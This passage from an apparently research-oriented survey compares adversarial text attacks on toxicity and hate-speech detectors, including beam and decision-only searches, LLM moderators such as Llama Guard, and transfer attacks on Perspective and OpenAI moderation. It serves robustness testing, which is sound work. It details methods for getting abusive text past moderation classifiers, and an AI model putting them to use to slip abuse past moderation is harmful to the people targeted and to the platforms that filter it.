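Beam search changed slightly fewer words than masking did, so heavier editing doesn't explain the gain. A ranked search makes each edit final before trying the next word, so if the limit allows only a few changes, it can use them up on a poor combination. Beam search can drop that combination and continue with another. On tweets, however, beam search took about nine times as many queries and ran for 2,938 seconds instead of 425.

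On the Jigsaw comments, the ranked searches succeeded almost every time, so beam search could improve on them only slightly. The genetic search did worse than every ranked search on these comments, but better than all of them on tweets, probably because its random changes cover a short text better than a long one.

Beam search using the tweet classifier's scores therefore found far more weaknesses than a ranked search with white-box access. ToxicTrap used only the size of the gradients, and only to rank words, so this result doesn't mean that gradients are useless. A full white-box search would also use gradients to choose the replacement, as HotFlip does.

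Meng and colleagues describe a synonym attack that uses gradients to choose both the word to replace and its replacement. It picks the word with the largest gradient, gets candidates from BERT, and drops those whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. It then computes which direction of change in the model's internal vector for the text would increase the loss, and keeps the candidate that moves the vector farthest in that direction. It recomputes the gradients before the next edit. ToxicTrap's comparison includes no such attack, so it can't show how much a full white-box search would find.

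### How many substitutes to allow

The number of substitutes per word changed the success rate on tweets even more than the search method did. These results come from attacks that used only synonyms and ranked words by masking.

| Source of substitutes | Jigsaw, two classes | Tweets | Queries per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors, 5 nearest | 86.04% | 33.65% | 22 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, 20 nearest | 96.75% | 66.70% | 41 |
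| Counter-fitted vectors, 50 nearest | 98.38% | 69.99% | 81 |
| WordNet | 89.59% | 56.66% | 32 |
| Masked language model, 20 suggestions | 93.29% | 65.23% | 34 |

The attack succeeded on about a third of the tweets with 5 neighbours per word and on 70 percent with 50. The first figure alone would make the classifier look fairly robust. Going from 20 to 50 neighbours raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points and doubled the queries, so Bespalov and colleagues recommend 20.

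A longer list gives the program more chances to find a rare insult, but it also includes words further from the original in meaning. Without human judgments, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from rare insults and how much from changes in meaning.

The masked language model has the same problem. It produced the replacement "wolf", yet its success rate on tweets was almost as high as that of the 20 nearest neighbours, and it needed fewer queries. A tester who compared sources only by success rate and number of queries might well choose it.

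Stricter limits can lower the rate just as sharply. TextFooler's figures work out to a success rate of 93.2 percent against BERT on Yelp reviews. Yoo and colleagues attacked the same kind of model on the same dataset, also using counter-fitted vectors and deletion ranking, and succeeded in 33.7 percent of attempts. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its substitute, and a score of at least 0.9 on a separate measure of whole-text similarity. The two tests used different trained copies of BERT and may have differed in other settings, but the stricter limits are the most likely reason for such a large gap.

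### Search comparisons on other texts

In ToxicTrap's tests, beam search brought a large gain only on the tweet classifier. Yoo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on ToxicTrap, compared searches more broadly, on reviews and sentence pairs. Their results for BERT on short film reviews look much like ToxicTrap's on tweets.

| Search | HowNet synonyms | Counter-fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Masking ranking | 53.6% (58 queries) | 17.8% (28) |
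| Weighted saliency | 73.6% (205) | 21.0% (41) |
| Full greedy search | 78.6% (214) | 20.6% (35) |
| Beam of 8 | 81.2% (632) | 21.8% (175) |

With synonyms from the HowNet dictionary, beam search beat masking by almost 28 percentage points. Most of that gain came from reconsidering all the words after each edit, which the full greedy search also does. Keeping eight texts instead of one added only 2.6 points and tripled the queries. Bespalov and colleagues didn't test a full greedy search, but it might have found most of what beam search found on tweets, with far fewer queries.

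With counter-fitted vectors and the 0.9 limits, the choice of search hardly mattered, probably because the limits left few substitutes for even a thorough search to try. A stronger search is most useful when the rules allow many edits and the simple search often fails.

Gradient ranking did no better in this comparison than in ToxicTrap's. Masking and deletion succeeded at least as often as gradient ranking in 12 of 15 settings. On Yelp reviews with HowNet synonyms, gradient ranking succeeded on 77.6 percent of attempts and masking on 92.3 percent.

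More elaborate searches did little to improve results. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of texts towards the best versions found so far, used about 6.3 times as many queries as a beam of 8 and gained an average of 1.2 percent. The genetic search beat the beam of 8 in only one setting. Weighted saliency improved on masking but used more queries than the full greedy search in 8 of 15 settings and did slightly worse on average.

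Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries a ranked search needs, but roughly quadruples the number for beam search, because beam search reconsiders every word after every edit. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for anything much longer. That would favour beam search for tweets and a ranked search for long comments.

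Even a ranked search can be slow on a long text. Shen and colleagues found that most of their attacks on hate-speech detectors needed more than 100 queries per text, and that most of those queries went to ranking the words. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tried to reduce the number of queries needed for ranking, and tested their methods on reviews and news.

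The starting point was BinarySelect, an earlier method that removes each half of the text in turn, continues with the half whose removal affects the classifier's output more, and repeats until one word is left. For a 200-word text, this finds a word in about 16 queries instead of 200. But it has to search again for each additional word, and it can miss important words when their effect is spread across both halves. Against DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, BinarySelect used 484 queries per successful attack, while ordinary ranking used 425.

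Belde and colleagues reduced the average number of queries to 362 by first finding the most influential sentence and then ranking the words inside it. Their success rate was 98 percent, compared with 99 percent for ordinary ranking. They report a saving of 25.82 percent and illustrate it with the fall from 484 queries to 362, but 484 is BinarySelect's figure. Compared with ordinary ranking, the saving is about 15 percent.

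The saving also depends on the model. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the sentence method averaged 436 to 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 for ordinary ranking. All these averages leave out failed attacks, which often use the most queries because the program continues until it runs out of words to try. A tester who plans around these averages will probably allow too few queries for a classifier that resists attacks well.

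## Searching when only the verdict is visible

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler rank words by how far the classifier's score falls, so they can't work on a platform that shows only its verdict.

### Why word ranking fails

In the DeepWordBug example, no single replacement in "You are a clueless clown" brought the score below the threshold. With decision-only access, the tester would see "toxic" all five times, so "clown" would look no more important than "a".

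A verdict that the tester can almost always predict carries little information. If one edit in 100 changes the verdict, each query returns an average of 0.08 bits, compared with one bit when both verdicts are equally likely. The tester therefore learns most from texts near the boundary between the two verdicts, and a clearly abusive comment is far from that boundary.

One way to estimate which parts of a text matter most to the verdict is to submit smaller pieces of it. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gets a verdict on each sentence, then adds sentences with the original label to the group of sentences with the other label. A sentence ranks highest if adding it alone changes the group's verdict. There is no similar signal within a sentence, so the program picks words by part of speech, starting with adjectives.

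On film reviews, TextDecepter lowered the accuracy of every classifier by more than 50 percentage points. It changed about 3 percent of the words in long reviews and 10 to 16 percent in short ones. Saxena mentions toxic-content detection as a case where platforms hide the scores, but the method is poorly suited to abusive tweets because many have only one sentence, which leaves no smaller piece to submit.

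### Starting from the other side

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reverse the direction of the search. Their program first changes the text heavily enough to get the wrong label, then works back towards the original:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words, one after another, until the label changes or it has replaced 30 percent of the words. Each substitute comes from the word's 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and has the same part of speech.
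2. It restores each original word separately to see which restorations keep the wrong label. It then combines those restorations, starting with the ones that bring the text closest to the original, and stops before the label changes back.
3. For the words that are still changed, a genetic search looks for substitutes that keep the wrong label and make the text more similar to the original.

The table shows the first two steps on an invented toxic text of 14 words. It leaves out the last six words, which stay the same throughout. Capital letters stand for original words and small letters for substitutes.

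| Query | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H | toxic |
| 2 | A b C D E F G H | toxic |
| 3 | A b C d E F G H | toxic |
| 4 | A b C d e F G H | toxic |
| 5 | A b C d e F g H | benign |
| 6 | A B C d e F g H | benign |
| 7 | A b C D e F g H | toxic |
| 8 | A b C d E F g H | benign |
| 9 | A B C d E F g H | benign |

Queries 2 to 4 don't show which word matters, but the queries after the verdict changes at query 5 do. Restoring D returns the verdict to toxic, while restoring B or E alone doesn't. The program needn't test G, because restoring it would recreate the text already tested in query 4. Query 9 restores B and E together, which leaves two changed words instead of four.

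In tests against BERT, the random start changed 20.1 percent of the words in IMDB film reviews. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0 percent, and the genetic search then reduced it to 3.1 percent.

With abusive comments, restoration can easily keep the wrong edit. Suppose the random start replaces "idiots" with "organisations", as in one of the failed ToxicTrap edits, along with several ordinary words. The program restores the ordinary words because the verdict stays "benign", but it keeps "organisations" because restoring "idiots" would change the verdict back to "toxic". The result differs from the seed text by one word and may score high on similarity, but it no longer contains the insult.

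### Three ways to save queries

Later attacks keep the random start but try to use fewer queries to reduce the number of changed words.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates a form of word importance from the verdicts. It keeps a weight for each position in the text. After changing the word at a position, it lowers that position's weight by 0.5 if the label stays wrong and raises it by 0.5 if the correct label returns. It then concentrates on low-weight positions, where it restores the original word or tries another synonym.

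On IMDB reviews, removing these weights lowered the success rate only from 81.5 to 79.6 percent, but raised the share of changed words from 3.4 to 6.2 percent. The weights therefore mainly help the program succeed with fewer changed words.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses the order of restoration more carefully. After restoring each word, it recalculates which restoration would bring the text closest to the original. With 20 changed words, this takes up to 210 queries. For each word that it can't restore, it tries five random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that preserves the wrong label. It then uses word vectors and a sentence-similarity model, which require no queries, to choose a direction in which to look for a better synonym.

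Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that such searches miss good combinations because they fix one choice before making the next. LBA picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a new synonym for it. Before querying the classifier, it estimates whether the change is worthwhile from the text's similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. It can therefore reject most poor proposals without a query. It also sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it get out of dead ends.

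LBA still changes only positions that the random start changed, so an unlucky start can rule out the best edit. Guo and colleagues report that LBA beat earlier decision-only attacks on six models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

### Why a starting success near 100 percent means little

In the HQA-Attack tests, the random start alone reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 0 and 5.7 percent. All the attacks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared use this same start and keep the wrong label from then on, so they have the same success rate. The paper therefore compares them only by similarity and the share of words changed.

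Against one of the classifiers, a convolutional network, the random start changed 31 to 43 percent of the words, depending on the dataset. For short film reviews, the altered text's average similarity to the original was only 0.18. After edits this large, a classifier may well be right to change its answer. By the end of the search, HQA-Attack had reduced the share of changed words to between 3 and 11 percent.

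The success rate becomes informative once the tester fixes the size of the edit. If $m_i$ is the smallest number of changed words that the search found for text $i$, $n_i$ is the length of that text, and $N$ is the number of texts attacked, then

$$\text{success rate at limit } r = \frac{\text{number of texts with } m_i/n_i \le r}{N}.$$

A tester can run the search once, record $m_i$ for each text, and calculate the success rate at several limits. A text on which the search fails counts as a failure at every limit. A larger query budget raises this kind of attack's success rate mostly by giving the program time to bring more texts under the limit.

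Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, tested seven decision-only attacks under much stricter limits than earlier papers used: at most 1,000 queries, changes to at most 10 percent of the words, and a similarity of at least 0.9. The table compares results on AG News from four papers. The success rates in the first and fourth rows are calculated from accuracy before and after the attack, assuming that HQA-Attack started from the same 94.2 percent accuracy as the first attack.

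| Attack | Tested by | Classifier | Query limit | Edit limit | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Maheshwary and colleagues | BERT | none given | 25% | 93.8% | 12.2% |
| Genetic search | Yu and colleagues | BERT | 2,000 | 25% | 54.7% | 13.4% |
| TextHacker | Yu and colleagues | BERT | 2,000 | 25% | 63.2% | 11.9% |
| HQA-Attack | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | none given | 97.0% | 11.0% |
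| HQA-Attack | Chen and colleagues | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 10%, similarity 0.9 | 32.5% | 6.0% |
| TextHacker | Chen and colleagues | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 10%, similarity 0.9 | 9.8% | 4.8% |

The genetic search succeeded on 93.8 percent of attempts in its first paper and on 54.7 percent in the TextHacker tests. The query limit in those tests probably explains most of the drop, since the original search could run for 100 rounds of 30 texts each. Yu and colleagues also used four synonyms per word, while Maheshwary and colleagues used 50. If the four-synonym setting applied to every attack in the comparison, it would also have contributed to the drop.

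HQA-Attack's success rate fell from 97.0 percent without limits on edits to 32.5 percent with them, using the same number of queries. The classifiers also differed, but the limits are more likely the cause. Without them, the attack's finished AG News texts had an average similarity of 0.74 to the originals, so many would have failed a minimum of 0.9.

The limits can also change which attack looks best. In Yu and colleagues' tests on AG News, TextHacker beat TextHoaxer, an older attack that uses word vectors to search for similar texts, 63.2 to 52.0 percent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, TextHoaxer won, 27.3 to 9.8 percent. TextHacker tries to change few words and doesn't measure sentence similarity, which puts it at a disadvantage when the rules require a similarity of 0.9.

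Even that minimum lets poor edits through. One film-review edit that passed it begins "coldly are now two signs that".

### Running several attacks in turn

Chen and colleagues also ran attacks one after another, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Their method, OASIS, tries HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Each attack starts again from the original text, and all three share the 1,000 queries. They chose this chain from 210 possible ones through a search on 100 film reviews.

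Against DistilBERT, the chain succeeded on 36.8 percent of the AG News texts, compared with 32.5 percent for HQA-Attack alone. On three other datasets, its success rate was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points higher than HQA-Attack's.

Gains this small may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues also tested a different chain that begins with HQA-Attack, using a fine-tuned language model and questions from Yahoo. This chain should succeed at least as often as HQA-Attack alone, because the later attacks run only when HQA-Attack fails, but they report 49.5 percent for the chain and 55.8 percent for HQA-Attack alone. Either the settings differed or the results vary by several points between runs.

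### How little of this concerns toxicity

The genetic search, TextHacker, HQA-Attack and OASIS papers all use reviews, news, question topics or sentence pairs, and none uses abusive comments. Their success rates may not hold for comments whose verdict depends on a single insult.

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) assumes that users can't see the classifier's scores, but its attack doesn't involve a search. It takes 50,000 words associated with toxicity from a separate set of comments and disguises them wherever they occur.

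*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) shows how much a tight query limit matters on toxicity data. The paper compares its attack, which sends no queries while building its edits, with score-based attacks limited to 10 queries per text. On Jigsaw comments, DeepWordBug succeeded on 8.1 percent of attempts and TextFooler on 0.0 percent. On HSOL, a second toxicity dataset, the rates were 7.1 and 0.2 percent.

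With a limit of ten queries, an attack on a nine-word comment spends one query scoring the seed text and nine ranking the words, which leaves none for testing an edit. A decision-only search would probably do no better under that limit, because it has to find a version that the classifier labels benign and then test undoing the edits one at a time.

### Language models as moderators

A language model can also act as a toxicity classifier. The developer gives it a set of rules and a comment, and it writes a verdict. Some models get extra training for this task. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter model, and ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

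Such moderators often return only the verdict, and that may be all that someone testing a hosted service can see. Someone who runs the model can usually also read the probability of the word that expresses the verdict, and can use it as the score in the ranked searches.

Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model, give some idea of how decision-only searches work in this setting. They attacked one version that had only received instructions and another they had fine-tuned for the task. The table shows success rates on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and on AG News.

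| Attack | SST-2, prompted | AG News, prompted | SST-2, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2% | 53.6% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| VIWHard | 45.4% | 45.4% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| LeapAttack | 34.6% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 40.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| OASIS chain | 48.7% | 60.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% |

HQA-Attack, which starts from a heavily changed text and restores words, was the strongest single attack on the fine-tuned BERT model but among the weaker ones on the prompted version. LimeAttack and VIWHard, which estimate the important words with a substitute model, did best on the prompted version. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A tester who chose HQA-Attack for its results on fine-tuned BERT would have measured a 19.3 percent success rate on the prompted version, where LimeAttack could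 reach 53.6 percent.

None of these figures measures how often abuse gets past Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or any other moderator. Qwen2.5 was classifying reviews and news, and Guo and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o on reviews. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that benchmarks for moderation models have paid less attention to whether a verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. It studies rephrased responses, a broader change than a misspelling or a synonym. For now, testers would do better to measure their own moderator than to rely on a rate measured on Qwen2.5.

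### When the same text gets two verdicts

Language models usually choose each word at random, according to its probability, so a model prompted to moderate comments may label the same comment toxic one time and benign the next. Always choosing the most probable word removes most of this variation, but a hosted service may not offer that setting.

Random verdicts can produce successes that have nothing to do with the edits. Suppose the moderator wrongly answers "benign" to a toxic comment with probability $q$, and the edits have no effect at all. If the answers are independent, a search that stops at the first "benign" succeeds within $B$ queries with probability

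$$1 - (1 - q)^B.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one false success is 63 percent after 100 queries and almost 100 percent after 1,000. Submitting every text three times and taking the majority verdict would lower the error rate per text to about 0.03 percent. The chance of a false success after 100 texts would then be about 3 percent, but the search would need three times as many queries.

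The tester should also resubmit each edited text, say 20 times, and do the same with the seed text. If the moderator labels the seed text benign 2 times in 20 and the edited text benign 12 times in 20, the edit raised the chance of getting through from about 10 to about 60 percent. The 12 shouldn't include the verdict that ended the search, because the search selected the text for getting that verdict.

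When verdicts are random, a search that edits the original text and stops at the first "benign" gets extra chances to succeed, while a search that restores words can lose a text that worked, because a single mistaken "benign" may lead it to restore a word that had to stay changed. This would fit the reversal on the prompted Qwen2.5, but Chen and colleagues don't report repeated queries, so other causes are just as possible.

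Repeated queries can also recover some of the information that the service hides. If the moderator flags a comment 90 times in 100, but only 60 times in 100 after the tester replaces one word, that word probably matters. The share of "toxic" answers serves as a rough score, with a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points in this example. Ranking the words of a 20-word comment this way would take 2,100 queries, compared with 21 when the service shows its score. If the moderator flags every version every time, the tester learns nothing from the repeats and has to start from a version that the moderator doesn't flag.

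## Testing with edits built on another model

A tester who can't send hundreds of queries to a classifier can use a transfer attack instead. The tester runs the search on a different model, then submits each finished text to the classifier once.

Classifiers trained on similar comments tend to make the same mistakes, because they learn to associate the same words with abuse. If an unusual insult is missing from two classifiers' training sets, both will probably miss it, so replacing a familiar insult with the unusual one may cause both to misclassify the comment.

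Shen and colleagues found this kind of overlap among three hate-speech detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and TweetHate, an open-source model trained on tweets. For each detector, they ranked the words in 1,000 texts by influence and listed the top 15. Seven words were on all three lists, including "weak", "confused" and "lesbian".

An edit can also transfer because it removed the abuse, as when "organisations" replaced "idiots". Such edits probably transfer more easily than real adversarial examples, since they don't depend on both models making the same mistake. Checks by human readers are therefore at least as necessary in a transfer test as in a direct attack.

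### Fixed texts and responsive searches

Transferred texts are a fixed set. The tester submits each one, counts the "benign" verdicts and stops, whereas a search would try another edit.

A fixed set, such as TaeBench, takes little compute to run and gives every classifier the same texts, so it is useful for comparing two classifiers or two versions of one. The tester should also submit the seed texts and leave out any that the new classifier doesn't flag, along with their edited versions. Otherwise, a classifier that misses more of the unedited abuse will seem easier to attack.

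The comparison can still be unfair, because the edits exploit the weaknesses of the model the tester built them on. A classifier similar to that model will probably do worse than an equally fragile one with different weaknesses.

A good result on old edits can also be misleading. The updated Perspective gave the 2017 misspellings much higher toxicity scores, but new edits by Gröndahl and colleagues still got past it.

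### Direct attacks on three detectors

Shen and colleagues ran direct and transfer attacks on the same three detectors, so their results are the closest available comparison of the two. They had six language models write about 34 identity groups, such as religions and nationalities, and labelled the texts by hand. They then selected 120 of the hateful texts that all three detectors flagged.

They then ran five attacks with access to each detector's scores. Four are the word and character attacks from earlier sections, and the fifth uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per text.

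| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.6% (329) | 97.4% (222) | 97.5% (207) |
| PWWS | 93.3% (504) | 90.3% (456) | 88.3% (457) |
| TextBugger | 84.9% (194) | 83.3% (137) | 78.3% (131) |
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% (126) | 72.8% (100) | 75.8% (82) |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% (19) | 93.9% (11) | 83.3% (17) |

TextFooler got almost every text past all three detectors. DeepWordBug used fewer than half as many queries but succeeded less often.

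"Success" refers only to Perspective's score for attacks on someone's identity and the OpenAI service's score for hate. Both services also score other kinds of abuse. An edited text could pass as "not hate" and still get a high score for insult or harassment, so a platform that also used those scores might have caught some of these texts.

The seed texts also differ from ordinary posts. The detectors generally did better on the generated texts than on a set of human-written comments. Perspective's F1 score, for example, was 0.821 on the generated texts and 0.679 on the comments. All three detectors also agreed on the 120 texts, so these probably include few borderline cases.

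### Whether the edited texts were still hateful

Shen and colleagues drew 30 texts, and three of the researchers judged how each attack had changed them. To pass, an edited text had to remain hateful and target the same identity group. If an edit turned the hatred on a different group, the text failed, although a platform would still want to remove it.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
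|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| PWWS | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| TextBugger | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Paraphrase | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |

In the first table, paraphrasing had success rates above 80 percent with fewer than 20 queries, but well over half of the paraphrases no longer met the definition.

The percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 20 to 30 texts, probably because the researchers judged only the edits that had fooled the detector. A single text would change a percentage by 3 to 5 points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

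The edits that failed the check had mostly changed the words that name a group. Those words strongly influence the detectors' scores, so a ranked search edits them early. Shen and colleagues therefore ran TextFooler again without letting it change those words.

| | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all words | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Success rate, identity words protected | 85.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
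| Still hateful, all words | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Still hateful, identity words protected | 95.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

Protecting the identity words lowered the success rate but seems to have raised the share of attempts that produced a hateful text that passed. On Perspective, without this rule, 96.6 percent of attempts succeeded and 73.3 percent of those texts were still hateful, so about 71 percent of all attempts produced such a text. With the rule, about 81 percent did. The share rose from about 84 to 95 percent on TweetHate and hardly changed on OpenAI's service.

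A stricter rule could help the attack because the search stops as soon as the verdict changes. If replacing the name of a group is enough to change it, the program tries no further edits, even though one might have fooled the detector and kept the text hateful.

### The same attack through a stand-in

For the transfer test, Shen and colleagues trained a separate stand-in model for each detector to reproduce its output. They ran TextFooler on the stand-in and submitted each finished text to the real detector once. They tried stand-ins based on two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and also ran a version of the attack that used the stand-in's gradients.

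| Where the search ran | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the detector itself | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| RoBERTa stand-in, scores | 47.1% | 32.7% | 49.6% |
| RoBERTa stand-in, gradients | 48.7% | 37.2% | 51.3% |
| BERT stand-in, scores | 37.8% | 25.4% | 20.8% |
| BERT stand-in, gradients | 38.7% | 25.7% | 21.0% |

With the better stand-in, a third to a half of the texts got past the real detector. Using gradients added little. Out of about 120 texts per detector, using them with the RoBERTa stand-in got roughly two more texts past Perspective, five more past OpenAI's service and two more past TweetHate.

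By the usual measure, the RoBERTa stand-ins were good copies: on unedited texts, they gave the same verdict as the real detectors 93.6 to 95.5 percent of the time. Yet more than half of the edits that fooled the Perspective stand-in failed to fool Perspective itself. Agreement on unedited texts is a poor guide to agreement on edited ones, because a search looks for the stand-in's weak points, and the real detector doesn't share many of them.

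TextFooler probably makes this worse, because its texts often score just below the stand-in's threshold. The edit then fails if the real detector scores the text even slightly higher.

The TweetHate column suggests that a shared architecture helps. TweetHate is based on RoBERTa, and changing the stand-in from BERT to RoBERTa raised the success rate by 29 percentage points on TweetHate, but by only 9 on Perspective and 7 on OpenAI's service. On unedited texts, the RoBERTa stand-in also agreed with TweetHate more often than the BERT one did, but only by about 2 percentage points.

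The amount of training data also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained the TweetHate stand-in on far fewer texts, the success rate fell from 49.6 to 23.3 percent. A transfer rate depends on both the stand-in and the classifier under test, so a low rate may only mean that the stand-in was poor.

These results may also somewhat overstate how well the transfer attack works. Shen and colleagues drew the 120 seed texts and the stand-ins' training texts from the same collection, and don't mention keeping them separate. Most of the seed texts were therefore probably in the training data, so the stand-ins would have learned the real detectors' output for them.

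### What "one query" leaves out

Shen and colleagues count one query per text for the transfer attack, compared with 207 to 329 for direct TextFooler. They leave out the several thousand texts that each detector had to label as training data for its stand-in. Spread over the 120 attacked texts, these labels add about 50 queries each. The transfer attack still uses fewer queries per text, and the difference would grow if more texts were attacked, but it is much smaller than in the published counts.

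The reported gain in speed needs a similar correction. Excluding the time to train the stand-ins, the transfer attack was 13 times faster per text than the direct attack on Perspective and 21 times faster on OpenAI's service. On TweetHate it was slightly slower, taking 2.0 seconds per text instead of 1.75. The gain seems to come from not having to wait for a remote service, so it would help little when testing a classifier on one's own hardware.

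The transferred texts were also more heavily edited. TextFooler changed 18.9 percent of the words when it ran on the RoBERTa stand-in for Perspective, and 11.9 percent when it ran on Perspective itself. Shen and colleagues report no human check of the transferred texts, so we don't know how many were still hateful.

In the direct attack on Perspective, 26.7 percent of the successful edits failed the human check. If the same share of the transferred edits had removed the hatred, and Perspective had rightly passed all of them, those edits would make up more than half of the 47.1 percent.

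### Why a transfer rate is usually a lower bound

If a transferred text obeys the limits on edits and fools the classifier, then the limits allow at least one edit that works. A search that tried every allowed edit would find it. Let $A(x)$ be the set of allowed edits of a seed text $x$, and let $t(x)$ be the transferred one. Whenever $t(x)$ is in $A(x)$,

$$F(t(x)) = \text{benign} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some } x' \in A(x) \text{ has } F(x') = \text{benign}.$$

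A transferred text can fail when a different edit would have worked, so the transfer rate can be lower than the success rate of a complete search under the same limits, but not higher.

A tester who had only the RoBERTa transfer results would have concluded that Perspective resisted the attack on about half of the texts, but the direct search got nearly all of them past Perspective.

In practice, a direct search can miss edits that would work, for example when it runs out of edits or queries, or follows misleading gradients, so a transfer attack occasionally does better. To account for this, a tester can submit the transferred text first, run the direct search if that fails, and count a success if either works. The combined success rate then can't be lower than the transfer rate.

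The bound also requires both attacks to have the same limits on edits and the same definition of success. If the transferred texts are edited more heavily than the direct search allows, neither rate bounds the other. And if many of the transferred texts are no longer abusive, the transfer rate isn't a lower bound on how much abuse gets through.

### Edits chosen from public data

The stand-in models learned from the detectors' own output. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* shows how much damage an attack can do without that output. The researchers used a simple model, trained on public comments from Jigsaw's second competition, to get a list of words to disguise. Their program disguised those words and added repeated harmless phrases to the text.

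They tested the edits on four classifiers they had trained themselves, using Wikipedia comments and a set of tweets. The table shows each classifier's recall, the share of toxic texts it flagged.

| Classifier | Wikipedia: before, after | Recall lost | Tweets: before, after | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822, 0.344 | 58.2% | 0.621, 0.246 | 60.4% |
| fastText | 0.902, 0.485 | 46.2% | 0.633, 0.350 | 44.7% |
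| ELMo | 0.887, 0.569 | 35.9% | 0.596, 0.350 | 41.3% |
| BERT | 0.914, 0.597 | 34.7% | 0.721, 0.342 | 52.6% |

The share of recall lost is close to an attack success rate. The two are equal if no edit makes the classifier catch a toxic text it had previously missed. Each such catch would offset one success, so the true success rate is at least as high as the figure in the table.

The word list came from website comments, but the losses on tweets were about as large, and much larger for BERT. This suggests that an attacker may not need data from the same site. The tweet figures are less certain, however, because the test set had only 860 texts.

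The attack's word list also left out some plainly toxic words, and the researchers think a better list would make the attack more effective.

To check the edits, ten people rated 200 comments for toxicity. Each comment received two ratings in its original form and two in its edited form, and nobody saw both forms of the same comment. The original seemed more toxic in 14 percent of cases, and the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant.

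This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Half of the 200 comments were benign, so an edit could hardly make them seem less toxic. If most of the 28 comments that make up the 14 percent were among the 100 toxic ones, the edits made roughly a quarter of the toxic comments seem milder. The raters also judged a sample of all the edited comments, but a tester would want to know about the ones that fooled the classifier.

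### Rewriting half the text without any queries

Q-Faker, the query-free attack by Na and colleagues, keeps the first half of the seed text and uses GPT-2, an older language model, to write a new second half. A stand-in classifier, trained on a different dataset for the same task, supplies gradients that steer the wording towards a wrong label. Q-Faker produces one text and submits it once.

Na and colleagues compared Q-Faker with other attacks on the HSOL toxicity data. They ran the others against a BERT classifier until the attacks succeeded, then tested the edited texts on a convolutional network trained on different data.

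| Attack | Success on the convolutional network |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 37.0% |
| CT-GAT | 43.2% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 49.4% |
| Q-Faker | 49.4% |

CT-GAT is a network trained on adversarial examples from earlier attacks. Q-Faker did no better than BERT-ATTACK here, although BERT-ATTACK only replaces words.

TextFooler's 37.0 percent is in the same range as its transfer rates on the hate-speech detectors. On the disinformation, spam and sensitive-information tasks, only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of its attacks transferred. One possible reason is that toxicity classifiers depend on the same small set of words. Another is that TextFooler often removes the insult, so the second classifier's new label is correct. Q-Faker's highest transfer rate was 64.6 percent, on sensitive information, so not every attack transfers best on toxic texts.

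Na and colleagues also tried Q-Faker on language models that they prompted to classify HSOL texts. It succeeded on 42.5 percent of attempts against LLaMA-7B, 43.9 percent against Mistral-7B and 42.8 percent against Gemma2-9B, but only 8.8 percent against DeepSeek-7B. Na and colleagues don't explain the lower rate. A tester who had tried only DeepSeek-7B might have concluded that the attack doesn't work on language models.

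None of these figures measures how often abuse gets past the classifier. Na and colleagues define success as any wrong label, so false alarms may count as successes. Q-Faker also discards half of the seed text, which may remove the insult. On HSOL, the finished texts had an average similarity of 0.53 to the originals, well below the minimum that most of the word attacks require.

Four people compared original and edited texts, but it is unclear whether any were toxic. The body of the paper lists HSOL as one of the two datasets in this check, but the results table lists a spam dataset instead.

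### Which tests someone could still repeat

Shen and colleagues published their results in 2025, but they don't give test dates or version numbers for Perspective or OpenAI's service. If a later test gave different results, the cause could be a change in the service or a difference in method. TweetHate is easier to retest because anyone with a copy can keep running the same model. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* and Q-Faker did not test any live moderation service.

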